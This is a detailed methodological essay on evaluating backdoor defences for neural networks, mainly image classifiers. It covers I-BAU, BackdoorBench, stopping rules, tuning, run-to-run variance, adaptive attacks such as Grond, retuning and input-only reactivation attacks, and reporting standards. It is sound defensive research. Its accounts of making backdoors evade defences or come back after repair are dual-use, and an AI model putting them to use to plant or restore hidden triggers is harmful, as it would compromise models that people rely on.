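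The defender must measure accuracy on images the model was not trained on. BackdoorBench draws its clean set from the training data, and a poisoned model can classify 99% of it correctly, so accuracy on those images is a poor indicator of damage from the defence. The I-BAU paper's Fine-Pruning runs used 1,000 of the 5,000 clean images to monitor accuracy during pruning and the other 4,000 for fine-tuning.

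A defender can't tell from an accuracy budget whether the backdoor is gone. In the I-BAU team's test of the hidden-trigger attack, rounds 20 to 90 almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy only from 84.58% to 84.06%. A defender watching only accuracy would have had no reason to continue past round 20.

A better stopping signal is the error that a new universal perturbation can still cause on held-out clean images. After each round, the defender searches for one, using more steps and several random starting points, and stops when the error has not fallen for, say, five rounds. The error may never get close to zero, because unpoisoned networks also have universal perturbations that fool them. The rule fails if the search can't find anything like the trigger.

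A sensible rule is to stop when the error levels off, or earlier if the accuracy loss or the number of rounds reaches a set limit. The evaluator knows the trigger, so they can record ASR after every round. If ASR was 12% where the rule stopped and 3% twenty rounds later, the rule stopped too early, and the defence itself may be fine.

### Defaults or equal tuning

Abad and colleagues ran every defence at the default settings in its official code. They call this the only fair and realistic option, but concede that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Wu and colleagues took a similar position in the 2022 supplement, because searching for good settings for every method in every cell would take far too much compute. They argue that even with unlimited compute, the results would mean little in practice, because someone facing an unknown attack has no rule for choosing those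 settings. They also regard sensitivity to settings as part of a method's performance.

Defaults were tuned on particular networks and datasets, though, so a comparison at defaults favours the defence tuned on similar cells. I-BAU's defaults come from a small VGG network, and *Trap and Replace* found them unsatisfactory on the residual network that other defence papers commonly use. Where a paper gave no values, Wu and colleagues searched for settings that roughly reproduced its published accuracy and ASR, then kept them for all other cells. This is also tuning, and it relies on ASR.

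The guidelines by Abad and colleagues require anyone who tunes one defence to put the same effort into tuning the others. That effort can easily become unequal. *Trap and Replace* tried 15 combinations of settings for I-BAU and five values for adversarial neuron pruning, but for two other defences it copied the best published settings because the original papers had used the same networks.

Tuning every defence with equal effort takes a lot of compute. With the earlier illustrative figure of 0.30 hours per repair, trying 15 combinations of settings on 12 models takes 54 hours for one defence and 216 hours for four, out of a budget of 350 hours. Trying five combinations per defence would take 72 hours for four defences.

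*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) argues that evaluators should optimise the attack's and the defence's settings against each other. With five settings on each side, one cell needs five trained models and 25 repairs. That takes about 13 hours instead of 1.5, so it is practical for only a few cells.

Whether a defender could choose the tuned settings in practice depends on how the evaluator scores them. A defender can't measure the ASR of the attack under test, so they couldn't use it to choose settings. Scoring on clean accuracy alone also fails, because it favours the gentlest repair, which may do nothing. *Mithridates* (2023) addresses a similar problem in choosing training settings by treating resistance to backdoors as a second objective beside accuracy. It notes that settings which stop an attack can also badly damage accuracy.

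A defender could measure that second objective with known triggers of their own. An evaluator can imitate this by tuning on attacks outside the main plan, such as the low-frequency attack, and trying the same number of combinations of settings for each defence. They then fix one combination per defence and run the main plan. If compute allows, they should also run their own defence at its default settings, which would take about 29 hours for the 96 runs in the main plan.

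Some defences can avoid choosing a single value for a setting. The defence in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) reconstructs a range of possible triggers, and one of its settings has to match the strength of the attack. When the attack is unknown, the defence combines models built with several values of that setting. The combination doesn't need tuning, though it does not always beat the best single model.

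### A consistency score that rewards failure

I-BAU ranked among the most consistent defences across datasets on a measure that Abad and colleagues call the mean absolute difference score. For each combination of the other settings, they average a defence's ASR across the datasets and find how far the ASR on each dataset is from that average. The score is the mean of these distances:

score = average over experiments of [ (1/D) Σ |ASRᵢ − μ| ]

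where D is the number of datasets, ASRᵢ is the ASR on dataset i and μ is the average for that experiment. A lower score means more consistent results. In this invented example, each defence faces the same attack on three datasets.

| Defence | ASR on the three datasets | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 99%, 99%, 99% | Unchanged | 0 |
| Ruins every model | 0%, 0%, 0% | Near random guessing | 0 |
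| Works, but less well on the largest dataset | 2%, 5%, 20% | Slightly lower | 7.3 |

The only useful defence gets the worst score because the formula measures how much ASR varies, and does not account for how high it is or for clean accuracy. Besides I-BAU, the methods with real scores near zero were Trap and Replace, which also reduced accuracy to almost nothing on ImageNet-1K, and PDB, which failed there completely. The score is useful only when read alongside the average ASR and the clean accuracy on each dataset.

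### How much results vary between runs

Abad and colleagues ran one CIFAR-100 configuration ten times, using BadNets on ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. Clean accuracy was stable across runs for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. An evaluator who ran each defence once and checked only accuracy would have missed this variation.

Wu and colleagues found less variation. They used random seed 0 for all 8,000 evaluations in the 2022 edition, which makes the results reproducible but samples the random choices only once. They then repeated some CIFAR-10 tests, which did not include I-BAU, with five seeds. The differences were small except for Neural Cleanse and for anti-backdoor learning at low poisoning rates. The two studies used different datasets and defences, and the low poisoning rate in the ten-run test may have made its results less stable.

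Neural Cleanse's results varied because its first step, deciding whether the model has a backdoor, detected the backdoor in some runs but not others. ASR dropped sharply when the defence found the backdoor and otherwise stayed high. Suppose five runs give ASRs of 2%, 2%, 2%, 98% and 98%. The mean is 40% and the standard deviation is 53 points, but no run was near 40%. Reporting that the repair failed in two runs out of five describes these results much better.

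Testing on more images does not reduce this kind of variation. Suppose a repaired model has an ASR of 10% on 5,000 triggered images. The standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 5,000) = 0.0042, or about 0.4 points

so the ASR on a much larger set of similar images would probably be between 9.2% and 10.8%. This range is for one particular model. If the evaluator trains and repairs three models in the same way and gets 4%, 10% and 22%, the mean is 12% and the standard deviation is 9 points. The standard error of the mean is then 5.3 points, more than twelve times the figure from the test images. With 10,000 images, the 0.4 would fall to 0.3 and the 5.3 would hardly change.

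This variation comes from both training the poisoned model and repairing it, and the best way to use compute depends on which source is larger. In the table, one source has a standard deviation of 8 points and the other 4. The times are based on 1.16 hours to train a model and 0.30 hours to repair it.

| Plan for one cell | GPU-hours | Standard error if training varies more | Standard error if the repair varies more |
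|---|---|---|---|
| One model, repaired three times | 2.1 | 8.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Three models, repaired once each | 4.4 | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Four models, repaired once each | 5.8 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Three models, repaired three times each | 6.2 | 4.8 points | 3.5 points |

If training causes more variation than repair, a fourth model helps more than six extra repairs and takes slightly less time. For an unstable defence such as Neural Cleanse, the extra repairs are better. Running the last plan on one cell gives a rough idea of which case applies.

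### More seeds or more cells

Running new cells usually improves an estimate of average performance more than running extra seeds on the same cells. Suppose true ASR has a standard deviation of 30 points between cells and 9 points between seeds within a cell. If the evaluator picks cells at random, 96 runs on 32 cells with three seeds each give a standard error of 5.4 points, while 96 runs on 96 cells with one seed each give 3.2 points.

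The number of seeds matters for claims about particular cells, such as "the defence removes Blended on VGG-19". The main plan uses three seeds because its results will support such claims and show where to look for failures. However, a cell that passes three times could still have a fairly high failure rate. If a repair fails on one in five trained models, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time, and ten runs will all succeed 11% of the time. An evaluator who wants to rest a claim on one cell should run ten seeds for that cell and three for the others.

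### Deciding what counts as success

The I-BAU paper counts a repair as failed if ASR stays at or above 20% or clean accuracy drops by more than 10 points. Other papers are stricter about accuracy. *BaDExpert* (2023), which detects triggered inputs instead of repairing the model, reports that one fixed setting kept ASR below 20% on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy loss of at most 5%.

The choice of threshold can change which defence looks best. This table counts each defence's successes at four thresholds on the eight CIFAR-10 attacks in the I-BAU paper's main table.

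| Threshold for success | I-BAU | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR below 20%, accuracy loss under 10 points | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| ASR below 20%, accuracy loss under 5 points | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| ASR below 10%, accuracy loss under 5 points | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| ASR below 5%, accuracy loss under 5 points | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

I-BAU succeeds on all eight attacks with the paper's threshold, but Neural Cleanse does better when ASR has to be below 10%. A few more rounds might have brought some of I-BAU's results below 10%, so this does not show that Neural Cleanse is the better defence. The change in ranking shows that someone who picks a threshold after seeing the results can often choose which defence ranks first.

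The evaluator should write down the ASR threshold before the first run. The no-attack controls give a baseline ASR for each trigger, which is a better starting point than a round number. The baseline may be about 2% on CIFAR-10 and should be far lower on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, so a 20% threshold is much looser on ImageNet-1K. A threshold five percentage points above the baseline would be about equally demanding on both.

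The evaluator needs a rule for combining seeds. Three models with attack success rates (ASRs) of 4%, 10% and 22% pass a 20% threshold on average, but one of them fails it. Requiring every seed to pass is safer for a defender, who will repair only one model. However, a defence is more likely to fail this rule with more seeds, so every defence in the comparison needs the same number.

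## Testing against attackers who know the defence

The main plan uses attacks that others designed without this defence in mind. A real attacker can read the defence paper first and use that knowledge at two stages. Before the defender repairs the model, the attacker can shape the poisoned data or the training so that the backdoor breaks an assumption the defence depends on. After the repair, the attacker can try to bring the backdoor back, which researchers call reactivation.

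Each attempt to break a defence's assumption requires training a new poisoned model. Reactivating a backdoor starts from repaired models the evaluator has already stored, and the simplest test takes seconds of GPU time per model.

### Four assumptions behind I-BAU

I-BAU runs a short search for one shared perturbation of length at most C. We can expect this search to find the trigger only if the trigger fits four assumptions.

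| Assumption | Fair test | Check that gives the result meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbation opens the backdoor on every image | An attack with a different trigger for each image | Put one image's trigger on another. If the backdoor still opens, the attack has a shared trigger after all |
| The trigger is no longer than C | One attack at several strengths, with trigger lengths from half of C to twice C | Repeat any failed repairs with a larger C |
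| The trigger adds the same numbers to every image | A warp such as WaNet's | Compare it with an added pattern that changes the pixels by the same amount on average |
| A short gradient search can reach the trigger | Two repairs of one poisoned model, with the search starting from zero and then from the true trigger | If only the second repair works, the search is at fault |

The test in the last row needs one extra repair and no training. It requires the trigger, so an evaluator can run it but a defender can't. In every row, the modified attack has to work on the undefended model about as well as the original did. For example, a trigger that is twice as long but succeeds half as often doesn't test the length limit.

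Breaking a defence's assumption doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives. WaNet and the input-aware attack change each image differently, yet I-BAU cut both to an ASR of about 10% in the tests in its own paper. The evaluator also has to state what the attacker controls, since an attacker who can only add data to a training set has fewer ways to break an assumption than one who trains the model and publishes it.

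### Published attacks on an assumption

The best-known adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and its patch-based sister Adap-Patch, target defences that inspect a network's internal features, which I-BAU does not do.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, ran Adap-Blend against nine repair methods on CIFAR-10. Its ASR stayed above 65% against three of the four pruning defences. The fine-tuning defences did better. I-BAU cut the ASR from 99.67% to 37.31% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.4 points, and FST cut the ASR to 1.19%. An evaluator who runs Adap-Blend against I-BAU is using an adaptive attack, but one adapted to a different defence.

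Xu and colleagues also proposed their own attack, Grond, to evade defences that look for a backdoor in the weights. In most poisoned models, a few neurons react strongly to the trigger, and pruning or fine-tuning can weaken them. Each of the 12 earlier attacks that Xu and colleagues tested failed against at least one weight-based defence. Grond's attacker controls the training and repeatedly weakens the neurons that stand out, which spreads the backdoor thinly across the network. The trigger is a faint pattern that resembles the target class. On one network, this trigger's ASR after a fine-tuning defence was 2.37% without the spreading step and 92.02% with it.

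The table shows the ASR that remained after I-BAU. ImageNet200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 76.02% | 29.22% | 26.06% |
| Blended | 8.84% | 38.27% | 30.81% |
| Narcissus | 51.74% | 80.74% | 56.19% |
| Grond | 93.92% | 94.30% | 87.75% |

The CIFAR-10 column is weaker evidence than the other two. In other groups' tests on this kind of network, I-BAU normally cuts the ASR of BadNets to 1–3%, but here it left 76.02%. Xu and colleagues gave I-BAU a clean set of 500 images, 1% of the training data, when the usual share is 5%. Part of Grond's success on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from I-BAU having too little clean data. On the other two datasets, I-BAU cut the ASR of BadNets to below 30% and barely reduced Grond's.

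Grond's trigger also fits three of I-BAU's four assumptions. It is a single pattern, the attacker adds it to every image, and on CIFAR-10 it changes no pixel value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Its length is therefore at most about 1.7, far below I-BAU's default limit of 10. Either the search didn't find the trigger or the repair didn't remove it. Because the limit is so loose, the search may settle on a longer perturbation that does more damage but is unrelated to the backdoor. Starting the search from the true trigger or lowering C would help to tell these explanations apart.

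Researchers who propose an attack should also test it against defenders who know how it works. Xu and colleagues tried two defences designed with Grond in mind. Pruning the neurons that react most to the true trigger reduced clean accuracy as it removed the backdoor. Adding noise to the weights lowered clean accuracy from 94.16% to 84.30% and left ASR above 99%. Neither test fine-tuned the model on triggered images with correct labels, which is a simpler use of the same knowledge.

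Zhu and colleagues designed an attack on their own defence, BI-BAU, which depends on separating the backdoor from the clean task. Using strengthened versions of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, they trained models to give triggered images nearly the same internal features as clean images of the target class. BI-BAU still cut the average ASR to 5.95%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.61 points, from 92.36% to 74.75%. With the ordinary versions of both attacks, it fell by about 9 points.

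Zhu and colleagues describe this as strong robustness, which is accurate for ASR. But the loss of 17.61 points exceeds the I-BAU team's 10-point limit for an acceptable repair, so the defender must choose between a backdoored model and a much worse one. If the evaluation had reported only ASR, the attack would have looked like a complete failure.

### Serious attempts and token ones

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and found that about 58% tested an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). This contradicts the survey's introduction, which says that authors "almost never" test defences this way. Abad and colleagues add that an adaptive test alone isn't enough to show that a defence works. Their count doesn't distinguish running one modified attack once from spending months trying to break one's own defence.

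Researchers who study adversarial examples, small input changes that fool a model, have more experience with this problem. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on attacks against language-model defences, they found that simple algorithms that needed little compute could break defences far more effectively than any human could by hand. The usual algorithm was projected gradient descent, which changes the input to increase the model's loss while keeping the change within a size limit. For most defences, the best approach was for a person to write attack code for that defence and run it.

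An adaptive attack should target something the defence depends on, and the report should name it. WaNet's triggers are hard to see, but that doesn't make it an adaptive attack on I-BAU, which doesn't use the poisoned images. The evaluator should also run the attack against the defence, find out why it failed and revise the attack, probably many times. If the defence author tried 15 combinations of settings, one untuned attack is not a serious test.

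It also helps to increase the attacker's strength until the defence breaks, which confirms that the attack code works and shows the strength at which the defence fails. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, did this with a reactivation attack that alters the trigger. As they allowed larger changes, the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100% against every defence they tested. If even an unrealistically strong attacker fails, the attack code probably has a bug.

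By these standards, the BI-BAU test is more than a token one, because it targets the method's central assumption. But the paper reports only one level of feature overlap. Zhu and colleagues accept that much greater overlap might defeat BI-BAU, and tests with increasing overlap would have shown how much it can withstand.

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes existing automated attacks on them as slow, expensive and in need of a lot of tuning, and notes that human experts routinely do better. A failed automated search for a trigger is therefore weaker evidence that a defence has repaired a language model than that it has repaired an image classifier. Evaluators of a defence such as BEEAR should also have people try to set off the backdoor by hand.

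### Whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed

A repaired model can ignore its old trigger and still hold most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, check for this with the Retuning Attack. On CIFAR-10 it works like this:

1. Take a repaired model and measure its ASR.
2. Put together about 1,000 training images. Nearly all are clean, and between one and ten are poisoned, depending on the attack.
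3. Fine-tune the model on these images for five epochs.
4. Measure ASR again.

A model that never had the backdoor should not be able to learn it from a few poisoned images. A repaired model that relearns the backdoor almost at once probably kept part of it. This reasoning works only if the number of poisoned images is small enough. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets because ten would have raised the ASR of a clean model significantly.

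They therefore ran two controls. One was a clean model that they retuned in the same way. The other was exact purification, in which the defender knows the true trigger and fine-tunes the poisoned model on triggered images with correct labels. No real defender could do this, but this control shows that a repair can withstand retuning. The table gives ASR before and after retuning on a ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate. SSBA is another name for the ISSBA attack, and LC is a clean-label attack.

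| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Exact purification | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 1.14% → 3.90% | 1.67% → 2.69% | 1.24% → 3.31% | 4.92% → 8.31% |

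Before retuning, all four ASRs in the I-BAU row are below 6% and clean accuracy is above 92%, so the defence appears to have worked. After retuning, the backdoor returned almost completely. It also returned with the other four existing defences that Min and colleagues tested on the same models.

### Why repaired models relapse

Min and colleagues explain the relapse by looking at the weights between the poisoned model and the repaired one. If W₀ stands for the poisoned weights and W₁ for the repaired weights, they build a series of mixed models

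W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

and measure the ASR of each. At t = 0 the mixture is the poisoned model, and at t = 1 it is the repaired one. For exact purification, ASR stayed low until the mixture was more than 80% poisoned model. For the ordinary defences, ASR rose above 20% once the mixture was more than half poisoned model. These defences had moved the weights just far enough to switch the backdoor off, so a little retuning could move them back.

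The explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a correlation across a few methods. Retuning doesn't have to follow the straight line back to W₀, and distance along that line may just be a sign of a more thorough repair.

The proposed fix, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the repaired model further from the poisoned one. At each step, PAM starts from the current weights W, moves a distance ρ towards the poisoned weights W₀, and computes the gradient there, where the backdoor is stronger. It then uses that gradient to update W. The training images include clean ones and ones with a trigger reconstructed by another defence, BTI-DBF.

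PAM's average ASR after retuning was 4.55% on the ResNet-18 in the table and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet. However, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 for BadNets and LC on CIFAR-10 and to 0.5 for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way, so Min and colleagues suggest choosing it by clean accuracy instead, for example by requiring at least 92%.

The BI-BAU paper of June 2026 repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on a ResNet-18. In this table, "ideal unlearning" is the paper's version of exact purification. The last column shows results from a reactivation attack that changes only the input.

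| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | ASR after input-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal unlearning | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% | 44.99% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% |
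| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |

SAU went from second-best among the real defences to worst. Its ASR rose from 3.00% to 96.90% against BadNets and from 1.80% to 96.10% against WaNet. Anyone choosing a defence by ordinary ASR would have preferred SAU to PAM and ended up with the model whose ASR rose more.

After retuning, BI-BAU's average ASR was 12.48% and ideal unlearning's was 10.04%, but most of the ideal average comes from Refool, which returned at 70.80%. Without Refool, ideal unlearning averages 3.3% and BI-BAU about 12.6%. BI-BAU resisted retuning better than ideal unlearning on Refool and ISSBA and worse on the other eight attacks, including SIG, where its ASR was 33.77% against 0%. It is clearly better than the other real defences here, but it does not nearly match ideal unlearning, which uses the known trigger. On a vision transformer, BI-BAU's average after retuning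 was 19.30%, and BadNets returned at 54.98%.

The 70.80% may not measure what was left of the backdoor, because two poisoned images could have taught the model Refool afresh. Retuning a never-poisoned model in the same way would show whether they did, but the comparison table doesn't include one. The paper also gives the clean part of the retuning set as 0.02% of the training data, which is ten images on CIFAR-10, whereas Min and colleagues used 2%. This may be a misprint, but if it is correct, poisoned images made up as much as a third of the retuning set, and the attack was far harsher than the original.

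PAM's results also differ between papers. After retuning, BadNets had an ASR of 3.90% in Min and colleagues' tests and 58.10% in the BI-BAU paper's. Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's weaknesses to poor trigger reconstruction for attacks like SIG and Narcissus. That doesn't explain the BadNets gap, because the BadNets trigger is one of the easiest to reconstruct.

### Reactivation through the input alone

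Retuning requires the attacker to change the model's weights. Min and colleagues also built the Query-based Reactivation Attack for attackers who can't do this. A small network learns to add a faint extra change to each triggered image, so that the repaired model responds as its retuned copy would. A penalty discourages changes that would also fool a model without the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised ASR by an average of 66.13 points across five defences and had little effect on clean models.

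The method's name slightly overstates what it can do, because the attacker needs a retuned copy to imitate, and making that copy requires the repaired weights. An attacker without those weights could develop the changes on models they had repaired themselves. When Min and colleagues tested changes built for one defence on models repaired with other defences, the average ASR was 32.1%.

Zhu, Liang and Wu alter the trigger instead, searching for one small change to it that works on many images. With access to the weights, this raised the average ASR on I-BAU's repaired models from 6.80% to 84.77%, and on SAU's from 2.09% to 91.48%. With only queries, it reached 60.29% and 43.23%. But any model has ordinary weaknesses that a small universal change can exploit, so they ran the same attack on clean models. The table compares the results on clean models with the average over six defences.

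| Network and dataset | Clean model, weights known | Repaired models, weights known | Clean model, queries only | Repaired models, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, most of the attack's success does not come from a leftover backdoor. The attack succeeded 84.77% of the time after repair with I-BAU and 85.00% of the time on the clean model, so this result is no evidence that I-BAU left anything behind. When the attacker could only query the model, models repaired with SAU were harder to attack than clean ones, presumably because SAU trains against perturbed images. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap between repaired and clean models is much larger,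 and the attack seems to find something the repair missed.

These attackers may have an easier route, because someone who trained and published a poisoned model still has a copy of it. They can run well-known defences on that copy, find an altered trigger that beats them, and use it on the victim's model without querying that model first. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried this with groups of three defences. The altered triggers had an average ASR of 85.18% on models defended with I-BAU and 80.55% on those defended with SAU. The study did not compare these results with clean models, so some of the success may again come from ordinary weaknesses.

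### The Backdoor Existence Coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu also proposed a way to measure what remains without attacking the model. The Backdoor Existence Coefficient (BEC) compares the repaired model with the poisoned one and with a model that was clean from the start:

1. Find the neurons in the poisoned model that react most to the trigger.
2. Record how these neurons respond to triggered images in all three models.
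3. In each layer, calculate the similarity S between the poisoned model's responses and each of the other two models' responses. S is 1 for identical responses.
4. Rescale the result so that the clean model scores 0 and the poisoned model scores 1, then average over the layers.

BEC = average over layers of [ (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean) ]

If a layer has S_clean = 0.4 and S_repaired = 0.7, it contributes 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so by this measure the repair removed half of the difference. Only an evaluator can calculate the score, because it requires the true trigger and a clean model.

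Across the defences Zhu, Liang and Wu tested, BEC stayed well above zero even where ASR had fallen almost to zero. It was relatively low for I-BAU and SAU and high for FST, which resets the network's final layer and leaves the rest of the backdoor largely in place. For most attacks, the backdoor was easier to reactivate with an altered trigger in models with a higher BEC.

BEC doesn't predict the outcome of retuning nearly as well. In the BI-BAU paper, SAU and BI-BAU had almost the same BEC scores on WaNet (0.1765 and 0.1764), yet retuning raised WaNet's ASR to 96.10% for SAU and 12.80% for BI-BAU. Over the seven attacks with published scores, SAU averaged 0.115 and BI-BAU 0.108, while their average ASRs after retuning were about 80% and 10%. BEC describes how the model responds with its current weights, but the outcome of retuning depends on how easily those weights move back.

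The scale in that paper is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues passed BEC through a sigmoid because raw scores can be negative. A plain sigmoid maps 0 to 0.5 and 1 to 0.73, so no score should exceed 0.73, but one pruning defence scores 0.85 on Refool. The published values can rank the defences, but they can't be read as the share of a backdoor that remains.

### A threat or a diagnostic

Retuning seems an unrealistic threat. An attacker who can fine-tune the victim's model could plant a new backdoor with a few more poisoned images, whether or not the old one remained. Min and colleagues also call this level of access impractical.

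In one realistic scenario, a company downloads a model, repairs it, and then fine-tunes it on images from the web, where an attacker has poisoned five in every thousand. In Min and colleagues' tests, that much poisoning restored BadNets' attack success rate to 100% on a model repaired with I-BAU but had no effect on a clean model. The repaired model is therefore much more dangerous for this company than a clean one, although the two look identical in an ordinary test.

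ASR after retuning is a useful diagnostic even for a model whose weights will never change again, because it separates defences that ordinary ASR can't. It doesn't forecast attacks on such a model, though. The relevant threat is input-only attacks, since the attacker only has to submit an image. A claim that a defence removes the backdoor needs both the retuning test and the input-only test, with a never-poisoned model as the control, but neither test is necessary to claim that the defence lowers the ASR of the original trigger.

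### Spending a small attack budget

Retuning should come first because it takes very little compute. Min and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs on 50,000 images. Retuning for five epochs on 1,000 images takes a thousandth of that compute, or about four seconds at the illustrative training time of 1.16 hours. Exact purification, with 20 epochs on a clean set of 2,500 images, takes about 1%. Running both on all 96 models in the main plan would take a little over an hour.

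The 36 no-attack models can serve as clean controls. Retuning each model separately with each of the eight triggers takes 288 short runs, or about 20 minutes in total. The evaluator should do this before testing any repaired model and lower the number of poisoned images wherever a clean model learns the backdoor.

The 48 reserved runs, worth about 70 GPU-hours, can then go to attacks on the defence's assumptions. These should start in a cell where the defence did well, since there is no point in designing a clever attack for a cell where BadNets already works. One possible split is:

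| Stage | Runs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Three assumptions (shared, bounded, additive), four attack strengths each | 12 | One CIFAR-10 cell, one seed |
| Revising the most promising attack | 18 | The same cell |
| Final attack, with its design frozen | 18 | Six cells across three datasets, three seeds each |

The test of whether the search can reach the trigger needs no new models, so it isn't in the table. Freezing the design before the last stage stops the evaluator from reporting the luckiest of 30 attempts. With the illustrative times given earlier, the first two stages would take 12 hours and the last about 26. That would leave about 32 hours, enough for about 80 more attempts on CIFAR-10. Most of the effort should go into revising the attack, because attacks often fail at first for reasons unrelated to the defence.

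An evaluator with no compute in reserve can still run the retuning test and borrow an existing attack such as Grond, whose code is public. A borrowed attack is weaker than one tailored to the defence, so the evaluator should report that it was borrowed.

A successful attack disproves a claim of general resistance, unless it works equally well on a clean model. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. On a ResNet-50 defended with I-BAU, retuning restored the attack success rate to only 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for LC, but to 98.49% for Blended and 92.94% for SSBA. An evaluator who tried only BadNets and LC might have concluded that I-BAU mostly resists reactivation.

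A weak attack's failure is little evidence that a defence is secure. For illustration, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that some attacker could break a defence. If the defence is breakable, a weak attack would find the break 10% of the time and a strong attack 80% of the time. If the weak attack fails, the chance that the defence is breakable is 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%. If the strong attack fails, the chance is 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%.

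## Reporting the results and wording the claim

A paper can make a defence look stronger than it is by leaving out a control or a failed cell, or by claiming more in its abstract than its tables support.

### What to report and why

Abad and colleagues end their survey of 183 defence papers with recommendations. These are the ones that concern reporting, with the reason for each:

- Publish the code. About 80% of the papers did. Abad and colleagues could compare only defences whose code was public and ran, so a defence without code tends to drop out of later comparisons.
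- Give clean accuracy beside ASR, since a ruined model also has a low ASR. At AI conferences about 65% of papers reported ASR and 48% clean accuracy, and at security conferences the figures were 80% and 39%. Some of these papers detect backdoors instead of repairing models, so they may need other measures.
- Give the running time next to the time for the same job without the defence, on the same hardware. Only about 5% of papers report running time at all, and without it nobody can tell whether a defence is practical.
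- Run the defence on models with no backdoor. A defender often doesn't know whether a model is poisoned, so they will repair clean ones too. Most papers did not discuss what happens then.
- Repeat runs and report the spread, because ASR can swing between runs while accuracy hardly moves.
- Include attacks that hide in different places, such as the image, the network's internal features and its weights. Only nine of the papers reported any measure of how well the attacks were hidden.
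- Agree on a public list of baseline results that every paper would use, so that groups stop repeating each other's runs.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show how much a missing control can distort the accuracy loss attributed to a defence. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 models with the same recipe and seed. One model was poisoned with BadNets. The other, the clean model, had no working backdoor, but its training data included up to ten poisoned images because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. They then ran each defence on both models. I-BAU lowered the clean model's accuracy by 5.70 points, more than it lowered the poisoned model's, so removing a backdoor can't explain that loss. None of the six evaluation protocols they audited includes a matched clean model.

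They also traced the surprisingly small accuracy losses of some repairs to one setting in BackdoorBench. For WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, the benchmark schedules the first learning-rate cut for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so the cut never happens and the poisoned models finish with unusually low accuracy. Fine-tuning then raises it, which makes the defence seem to improve the model. Three defences based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a clean model trained by the WaNet recipe by 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 points when the model was trained with the benchmark's usual schedule. Of 48 defence papers that Xu, Xu and Zhu read in full, two relied on such results to claim that their method doesn't reduce accuracy.

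Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class, as *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues. With ten equal classes, a two-point fall overall could be a 20-point fall in one class and none in the others. An evaluator can report the worst class without extra runs.

### How the existing standards compare

BackdoorBench's leaderboard, the closest thing to a shared list of baselines, shows every pairing of attack and defence that Wu and colleagues evaluated under one protocol. They leave out methods with too many settings or with results that vary under the same settings, so unstable defences are probably under-represented. Mistakes in a shared baseline also spread to the work that uses it, as happened with the learning-rate schedule, so it makes sense to rerun a few leaderboard cells before copying the rest.

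NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper. One question covers the type of hardware, the compute used per run and in total, and whether the whole project used more compute than the published experiments, for example on failed runs. A paper should report this as well as the running time that Abad and colleagues want, because the checklist covers the compute used for the research, while the running time shows how long the defence takes for someone who uses it.

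NIST (2025), the US standards agency, finds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that results from different papers are routinely incomparable because they use different assumptions and methods. It recommends that researchers try to break the defences they propose, and that they compare defences on accuracy and robustness together. In the 2026 tests on ResNet-18, for example, BI-BAU without the target class beat SAU on both average clean accuracy and average ASR, so it is the better of the two. I-BAU kept about one percentage point more accuracy than BI-BAU but left a far higher ASR, so the choice between them depends on how much a defender values the extra accuracy.

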